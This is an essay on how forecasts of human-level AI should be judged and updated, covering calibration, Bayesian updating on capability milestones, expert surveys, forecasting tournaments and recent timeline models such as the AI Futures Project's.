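A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated even if their predicted date moves a year later every year. That record looks like a sign of bias because we expect people to notice and correct errors that always go in the same direction.

Suppose that AI is certain to arrive eventually and has a 1 in 30 chance of arriving in each year. The mean wait is thirty years, and the median is about twenty. At the start of 2000 the forecaster's expected date is the start of 2030. There are 29 chances in 30 that the year passes without AI, and then her expected date slips to 2031. There is one chance in 30 that AI arrives during the year, 29 years earlier than she expected. The average change is

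29/30 × 1 − 1/30 × 29 = 0

A forecaster can be confident that next year's forecast will be later than this year's and still be unbiased. If the mean wait is M years, the forecast date will almost certainly slip by one year, but a 1/M chance that it moves about M years earlier balances that slip.

We see only the predicted date slipping later, because people stop forecasting human-level AI once it arrives. The arrival would be the one large move in the other direction, and it would end the series of forecasts.

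A bias would show up much sooner in a collection of forecasts about different events. If thirty unrelated inventions each had a 1 in 30 chance of arriving each year, then in a typical year one would arrive decades early and the other 29 would slip by a year. If all thirty slipped for three years running, something would probably be wrong with the forecasts, because accurate forecasts would produce such a run only 5 percent of the time. A single invention would have to slip for ninety years to provide the same evidence.

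One of the large moves came recently in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. If the researchers' uncertainty followed a roughly exponential distribution, they gave this about a 4 percent chance of happening so soon.

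### Scoring a forecast before its date

We can't score a forecaster who says only "2046" until that year. If she gives a whole distribution, she also says how likely human-level AI is to arrive in each earlier year, so we can start scoring her at once.

To do this fairly, we have to include the events that have not happened yet. For an event that has happened, the forecaster scores the probability she gave to the year in which it came. For one that is still open, she scores the probability she gave to its not having happened by now, which is her survival function. Multiplying these figures together gives the chance she assigned to everything observed so far. (People usually add the logarithms, which gives the same ranking.)

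For example, two forecasters predict the dates of three unrelated milestones. For each milestone, one uses an exponential distribution with a median of twenty years, and the other uses one with a median of five years. One milestone arrives in the second year, and the other two are still open after five years.

| | 20-year median | 5-year median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance given to the milestone arriving in year two | 3.3% | 11.3% |
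| Chance given to the other two still being open | 71% | 25% |
| Product | 2.3% | 2.8% |

The forecaster with the shorter median did more than three times as well on the milestone that arrived, but she is barely ahead when the open milestones are included. Looking only at predictions whose dates have passed, as in the comparison of failed predictions described earlier, has the opposite bias and makes everyone look too optimistic.

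This method doesn't work for forecasts of human-level AI itself, because so far the best score goes to anyone who gave it no chance at all. Their score would stay perfect until human-level AI arrived, then become the worst possible. The method needs many events, some of which have happened.

A forecaster's full distribution can also be compared with a memoryless one. In 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, assuming that it comes before 2100. An exponential distribution with the same median and assumption would reach 25 percent in about 2037 and 75 percent in about 2069. The experts' curve is only slightly narrower, and the difference may mean nothing because each figure is a median across many people. The similarity doesn't show that the experts' prior is memoryless, since a forecast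 can have this shape at one moment for many reasons.

Asking the same people the same question again is more informative. A forecaster with a constant horizon has to lower her probability of AI by any fixed year as that year gets nearer. If her median is always twenty years away, her probability of AI by 2040 would drop from about 40 percent in mid-2025 to 39 percent nine months later. The panel's forecasts moved in the opposite direction on a related question, which asked about AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The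 changes are small and the question was not about human-level AI, but the forecasters were evidently not just moving everything back by nine months.

### Changing one's mind by the right amount

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a test of rationality that works even if we don't know what evidence the forecaster saw. A rational person should, on average, change her mind only as much as she becomes more certain.

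A forecaster's uncertainty and movement can both be calculated from p, the probability she gives to some event. Her uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and falls to zero when she knows the answer. Her movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. If she updates correctly from the right prior, her expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

Augenblick and Rabin give an example with two coin tosses, and the same numbers apply to a forecaster whose median for AI is always twenty years away. She estimates the chance that AI arrives within forty years, and she updates her estimate every twenty. Her first estimate is 3/4, so her uncertainty is 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/16.

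| What happens | Chance | Her answers | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives in the first twenty years | 1/2 | 3/4, 1 | 1/16 |
| AI arrives in the next twenty | 1/4 | 3/4, 1/2, 1 | 5/16 |
| AI does not arrive within forty years | 1/4 | 3/4, 1/2, 0 | 5/16 |

The movements, weighted by their probabilities, average 3/16. Her uncertainty also falls by 3/16, since by the end she knows the answer. If we collected many such forecasts from her and found an average movement of 6/16, we would suspect her of overreacting to news or forgetting what she already knew. An average below 3/16 would suggest that she was ignoring news or clinging to her first opinion, which is roughly what critics of AI forecasters allege.

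We can't apply the test to a list of predicted dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however wild or steady, could come from a rational person, because the series doesn't show how uncertain that person was. Moving an expected date from 2040 to 2060 is a big change for someone who was sure it would be within a few years of 2040, but a small one for someone who thought it might take a thousand years. The test requires the probability of a definite event by a definite year, and few of the old predictions include one.

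Even with probabilities, a single question can't show that someone moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, and if he never makes one, the total movement is tiny. Similarly, suppose a forecaster gives AI an even chance of arriving within twenty years and updates every year, but AI doesn't arrive in that time. Her movement is about 0.013, while her uncertainty falls by 0.25. She made no mistake, because her forecast would have moved a lot only if AI had arrived.

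Across many separate questions, forecasts that move little should be balanced by forecasts that move a lot. For 200 independent questions that start at even odds, total movement should be about 50, and Augenblick and Rabin show that it will be between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95 percent of the time. For twenty questions, the same calculation gives no lower limit. The calculation is conservative, and they use a sharper test on real data, but it shows that a handful of forecasts can prove little about whether forecasters are stubborn.

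Between 2011 and 2014, more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. By the sharper test, their forecasts showed 20 percent more movement than they should have. Those who changed their minds too much on one question tended to do so on others.

This doesn't show that AI forecasters avoid the opposite fault, because how far a forecast should move depends on the strength of the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found, in experiments and in betting and financial market data, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021). One more year without human-level AI is weak evidence, while a breakthrough can be strong evidence. If AI forecasters have the same tendencies, they will push their dates back too far in quiet years and bring them forward too little after a major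 breakthrough.

### The tournament's AI questions

Forecasts of nearer milestones provide the many events that these methods need. The largest test so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. By the middle of 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

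| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. But both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts expected 0.60 million, while the true figure was 0.01 million. General pessimism about technology therefore can't be the whole explanation for their AI forecasts.

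The four AI results are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they look. All four stem from the rapid improvement of language models after 2022, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The Olympiad question was also about which year AI would win gold, and it was resolved by 2025 only because the medal came early. If AI were still failing, the question would still be open and the superforecasters' low figure would look sensible.

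Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the trend formula.

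The tournament was also meant to show whose long-range views deserve more trust, but the results were disappointing. People who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than people who did badly. On a related AI question, due to be settled in 2030, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 percent.

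### Newer milestone forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has since put similar questions to a standing panel, and AI progress has often exceeded the panel's forecasts within months. In one survey, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts forecast that AI would score 33 percent in 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. AI matched that score soon after the survey closed and, according to Todd, had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

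In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast AI's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability. The research group METR, which produces the measure, defines a task's length as the time a human expert takes to complete it. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

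A question's wording can hide this kind of error. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Since AI did so in 2026, the forecast scores fairly well on a simple yes-or-no measure. But at a constant rate, 60 percent over about fifteen years is only 6 percent a year. Asking for the whole distribution would have shown how much probability the experts had placed on the years after 2026.

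Not everyone was too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who half expected human-level machines by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
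| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were a little easier than the starting figures suggest, since OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the FrontierMath score to 24 percent and the SWE-bench score to 71.7 percent. But the forecasters still clearly used evidence about how fast AI was improving. *AI 2027*, a scenario with even faster progress, instead overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that progress on the measures they had forecast ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

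Todd, who also predicted too little progress, attributes part of the error to misreading test scores. When scores are low, steady progress multiplies them instead of adding a fixed number of points, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent suggests that 10 percent will become 20, not 12. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent that September. Todd found and corrected this mistake about the rate of change, and reports making better forecasts since.

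Forecasting milestones well doesn't settle when human-level AI will arrive, however. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later forecast milestones about equally accurately. The two groups may agree about test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. A large part of their disagreement is about how closely benchmarks track progress towards machines that can do every job, and someone could be wrong about that even if they forecast every benchmark perfectly.

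The same difficulty now applies to machine forecasters. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI systems matched skilled human forecasters in July 2026 on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that the next task is to find out how quickly this skill declines as questions become less ordinary. The arrival of human-level AI is about as unusual as a forecasting question can be, and there are no earlier arrivals to test people or machines on.

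## How evidence of progress moves the distribution

A forecaster who learns only that human-level AI has not arrived can never move her median date earlier. Many forecasters have moved theirs earlier by decades since 2020, so something else must have influenced them. The obvious candidate is evidence of what AI systems can do, although changing the question or the people answering it can have the same effect.

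### A milestone against seventy years of waiting

Suppose a forecaster in 1956 considers two hypotheses equally likely. If progress is fast, the hazard rate for human-level AI is 4 percent a year, and if it is slow, 0.5 percent. The median wait is 17 years under the fast hypothesis and 139 years under the slow one.

At the end of 2026, seventy years have passed without human-level AI. The chance of this was 70 percent (e^(−0.35)) under the slow rate and 6 percent (e^(−2.8)) under the fast one. The forecaster now considers the slow rate 11.6 times as likely as the fast one, and gives the fast rate a probability of only 8 percent. Her average hazard rate is 0.8 percent a year, and her median arrival date is 122 years away.

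She then learns that AI systems can finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day. She decides that the chance of seeing this by 2026 was 60 percent under the fast rate and 2 percent under the slow one. (Both figures have to assume that human-level AI has not arrived, because she has already counted that fact.) The milestone is thirty times as likely under the fast rate, so she multiplies the odds on the fast rate by thirty:

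1/11.6 × 30 = 2.6

She now gives the fast rate a probability of 72 percent. Her hazard rate rises to 3.0 percent a year, and her median drops from 122 years to 26.

Each year without human-level AI multiplies the odds on the slow rate by e^(0.035), or about 1.036. It would take ln 30 / 0.035, or about 97, such years to cancel the milestone's effect on the odds. A single year without arrival is weak evidence because it is very likely under both hypotheses.

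The result depends on the factor of thirty. If she had put the chance of the milestone under the slow rate at 20 percent instead of 2, the factor would be three, and she would give the fast rate a probability of only 21 percent. Forecasters who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about how surprising those abilities would be if human-level AI were a century away. Some of AI's founders would have given a large factor to a machine that played great chess, because they thought such a machine would have captured the core of human thought. The machines that later played great chess could do little else, so the right factor was much closer to one.

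She also shouldn't assume that several milestones are independent evidence. If the same training methods produced a good programmer and a good mathematician, the second success was likely given the first, so multiplying by thirty again would overstate the evidence.

A constant hazard rate keeps the arithmetic simple, but progress could also raise the rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes how AI that helps with AI research might speed up its own development.

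### When elapsed time still matters

The forecaster's choice of start date matters less as evidence of this kind builds up. The table gives her hazard rate at the end of 2026 if she starts with equal odds in 1956 or in 2000. In this example, the two milestones are independent, and each is thirty times as likely under the fast rate.

| Evidence besides non-arrival | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
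|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| One milestone | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Two milestones | 4.0% | 4.0% |

A good enough measure of AI capability can make elapsed time irrelevant to the forecast. Someone who can see on a map that her train is thirty miles away and moving at sixty miles an hour learns nothing more from its not having arrived yet. The time she has already waited is useful only if the map leaves out part of the track.

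AI forecasters can measure how fast test scores rise, but they don't know what score corresponds to human-level AI or whether the tests miss something essential. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has a model with 33 parameters that predicts when AI will automate programming. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing one parameter moves the date from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether the length of tasks AI can complete will grow faster than exponentially, and a few years of data aren't enough to tell whether it will.

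Forecasters therefore adjust for the chance that their model is wrong. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, got about a 70 percent chance of automated programming by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035, but he thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. Someone who gave the model six sevenths of the weight, and the rest to a prior that put almost no probability on automation by either date, would get about 60 and 77 percent. A prior based on elapsed time is a reasonable choice for the remaining seventh.

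### Surveys since 2012

In their 2012–2013 survey, Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Most later surveys used a stricter definition.

| Survey | What AI must do | Median date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 years |
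| AI researchers, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2058 | 42 years |
| AI researchers, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 | 41 years |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 | 38 years |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 | 24 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 90% of the non-physical tasks in each desk occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 years |

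The horizon seems to have risen to about forty years and then fallen, and the event in the last row sets a higher bar for desk work than the one in the first. Someone who looked only at those two rows would think that experts had hardly changed their minds in fourteen years.

Part of the early rise probably comes from differences in who answered. Of the 170 people in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, and their median was 2040. The 29 who answered from a list of the most-cited AI researchers had a median of 2050, a horizon of 37 years. The horizon in the later surveys is only about five years longer than that.

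Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the median date moved two years later, so the horizon stayed almost constant. The 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers could be matched, the median moved from 2062 to 2076, lengthening their horizon by more than ten years. The change was not statistically significant in this small group, but it gives no sign that these researchers had come to expect human-level AI sooner.

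Over the same three years, researchers became much more optimistic about some tasks. In 2016 they gave an even chance of AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, 43 years away, and by 2019 they had moved that date to 2034, 15 years away. Their horizon for machines that could do almost everything did not change. They had noticed the progress in language, but seem to have treated it as weak evidence about other tasks, which corresponds to a factor close to one in the example.

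The change from 2022 to 2023 was much larger. The median for high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier, and the median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Non-arrival can't have caused either change. The two surveys were similar, so the wording probably didn't cause the changes either, although the respondents weren't all the same people. New evidence is the most likely explanation, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys.

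Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2019, researchers asked to name a year for each of several probabilities typically gave waits 57 percent shorter than those asked to give probabilities for set years. AI Impacts found a similar gap in 2023. A survey's headline date averages the answers to both kinds of question, so these dates are better evidence of a change in opinion than of when AI will arrive.

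The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is the newest in the table, but it doesn't show that experts have become more cautious since 2023, because the institute's panel includes people from outside AI research and the institute asked about a commercial product.

### The same shift in other methods

Other kinds of forecast have moved further than the surveys. Sarma and colleagues, in a review for the research organisation RAND, report that the median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* model, which compares the computation used to train AI with estimates for the brain, gave a median of around 2050. Similar calculations with newer data on spending and algorithms give dates around 2030.

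Sarma and colleagues take the agreement between methods as evidence that the shift is real, and consider its direction much more reliable than any particular forecast year. This seems right, but the methods are less independent than they look. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all saw the same language models improve, and many of them read each other's forecasts. If they all overestimate how strongly that improvement indicates that human-level AI is near, their forecasts will all be too early.

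Metaculus also has to define AGI by tests that someone can check. Sarma and colleagues note that this sets a lower bar than many definitions and probably makes its dates earlier than those from surveys. The lower bar doesn't explain why the site's forecasts have moved, unless users have changed how they read the question.

### Forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts, which cover the arrival of an Automated Coder and of Top-Expert-Dominating AI. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is close to human-level AI but harder to achieve.

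In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group reversed part of that change in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

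Kokotajlo's forecast moved earlier partly because he now estimated that the length of programming tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months, rather than every 5.5. He also had expected an Automated Coder to need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80 percent reliability, but reduced this to one year after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At a steady doubling time of four months, this lower requirement alone brings the date about six months closer.

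In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method that depends less on that guess. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI already doubles their speed, that an Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up, and that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which would put the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

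The present speed-up is hard to measure. Staff at Anthropic estimated a factor of about 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would delay it to 2030. METR thought the study's figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

This method gave similar dates to the older one based on task length and another based on company revenue, which encouraged the group. But the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Their forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so if a government or company slows it down, the dates could pass without showing that the forecasters were wrong.

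Other forecasters expect AGI even sooner. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with AGI but doesn't define the term (discussed in Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"). Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027.

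| Forecast | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
| METR's simpler model | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | about 2032 |
| Metaculus users | early 2026 | AGI by the site's own tests | about 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI as a commercial product | 2050, if before 2100 |

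Some scepticism concerns only the earliest of these dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance that Anthropic's prediction comes true at about 6 percent. Redwood, an AI safety group, instead expected that by early 2027 AI would roughly double the speed of research engineering and succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a day. Both forecasts now look about right. Todd suggests that whatever company leaders expect in six months will take between six and eighteen. If Anthropic's prediction slipped by the same proportion, powerful AI could arrive as late as 2030.

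The expert panel is more sceptical, with a median about twenty years later than Kokotajlo's for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Definitions explain little of this gap. Kokotajlo's definition is harder to meet in one respect, because it requires AI to match the very best experts. The panel's definition requires a reasonably priced product and agreement among most panel members that AGI exists, but these conditions seem unlikely to add twenty years. The panel and Kokotajlo seem to disagree about how much to infer from recent progress.

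### A fixed date, an earlier date or a shorter horizon

A horizon can shrink because time passes while the predicted date stays the same, or because the forecaster moves the date earlier. On Metaculus, the horizon fell from about 50 years in 2020 to about seven in early 2026. Of that 43-year drop, six years came from the passage of time and 37 from an earlier predicted date. AI researchers' horizon fell by 14 years between 2022 and 2023, with one year from the passage of time and 13 from an earlier predicted date.

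Individual forecasters have been less consistent. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, which here means Top-Expert-Dominating AI. These are some of Kokotajlo's, with the April 2026 figure worked out from the change he reported:

| Forecast made | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | 52 |
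| Early 2020 | about 2050 | 30 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | 5 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | 3 |

The first two dates are guesses based on the probabilities he gave for 2040, and the third was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. Even so, the date clearly moved much earlier between 2018 and 2022. It then stayed at 2027 for two years while the time remaining shrank. During 2025 it moved more than three years later, faster than the one year per year in Bostrom's complaint, and in early 2026 it moved earlier again.

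Kokotajlo probably saw some encouraging evidence of progress during the two years in which his forecast seemed not to change. If he had given AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by January 2025, its absence alone should have moved his median to the date by which he had originally given it a 55 percent chance. His median could have stayed at 2027 only if encouraging evidence offset that delay, or if the delay was small enough for rounding to hide.

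Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2032 in December 2024, and 2035 by the end of 2025. In April 2026 he moved it about a year and a half earlier. He attributes the first large change to underestimating how fast AI would improve on two tests, MATH and MMLU. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was troubled that Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates had not converged, even though Kokotajlo's median was by then less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. One might expect the forecasts of two people who work together and see the same evidence to converge as the event approaches.

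### Has human-level AI already arrived?

By late 2026, AI systems could finish programming tasks that take a person a day. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Some people now think human-level AI is already here.

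The strongest argument for this is that no person could meet a definition of human-level AI that requires matching a specialist in every occupation. Most people can't write software, draft a contract or follow a proof in number theory. AI already does better than a typical person on a very wide range of desk work.

AI has also passed tests that earlier forecasters expected it to pass last. At the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, participants gave AI an even chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030 and of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Alpöge's guidance, came nineteen years before the second date. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the proof is surely research of that quality.

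Others point out that AI's abilities are very uneven. Sarma and colleagues note that a system better than people in 80 percent of fields might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields remain. On the test that *A Definition of AGI* adapted from human psychology, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent, with serious weaknesses in long-term memory. Newer models may do better, but even a clever person who couldn't remember last week's work would struggle in most jobs.

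Success in mathematics may also be weaker evidence about ordinary work than it seems. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so an AI system can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail. Few jobs offer such a reliable check. AI companies also still employ human programmers, which they would have little reason to do if AI could already do everything a programmer does. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled these programmers' speed, far short of the twentyfold speed-up he associates with replacing them.

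If human-level AI means doing virtually any cognitive task as well as a person who does that task for a living, the case that it hasn't arrived yet is stronger than the case that it has. If it means outperforming a typical person at most tasks that can be done at a desk, the case that it has arrived is at least as strong. More evidence about the machines won't settle which definition forecasters had in mind.

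All of the priors assume that forecasters can observe that human-level AI has not arrived. Until recently they could, since nobody could reasonably claim that the computers of 1976 or 2006 were as capable as people. Now forecasters may observe only that people disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived.

Suppose a forecaster gave human-level AI a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and thought that if it did arrive, there was an even chance people would still be arguing about whether it had. The chance of no agreement that it has arrived is 60 percent plus half of 40 percent, or 80 percent. Arrival accounts for 20 of those 80 percentage points, so if there is no agreement, her probability that human-level AI is already here falls from 40 to 25 percent. It would fall to zero if it were clear that human-level AI had not arrived.

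If people always raised the standard after each success, they would never agree that human-level AI had arrived, whether or not AI had met her original definition. Her probability would therefore stay at 40 percent even after another seventy years without agreement. To learn from waiting, she has to choose a definition in advance and keep it. The *State of AI Report* did not do this for "AGI 2027", so two people could look at the same machines at the end of 2027 and grade the prediction differently.
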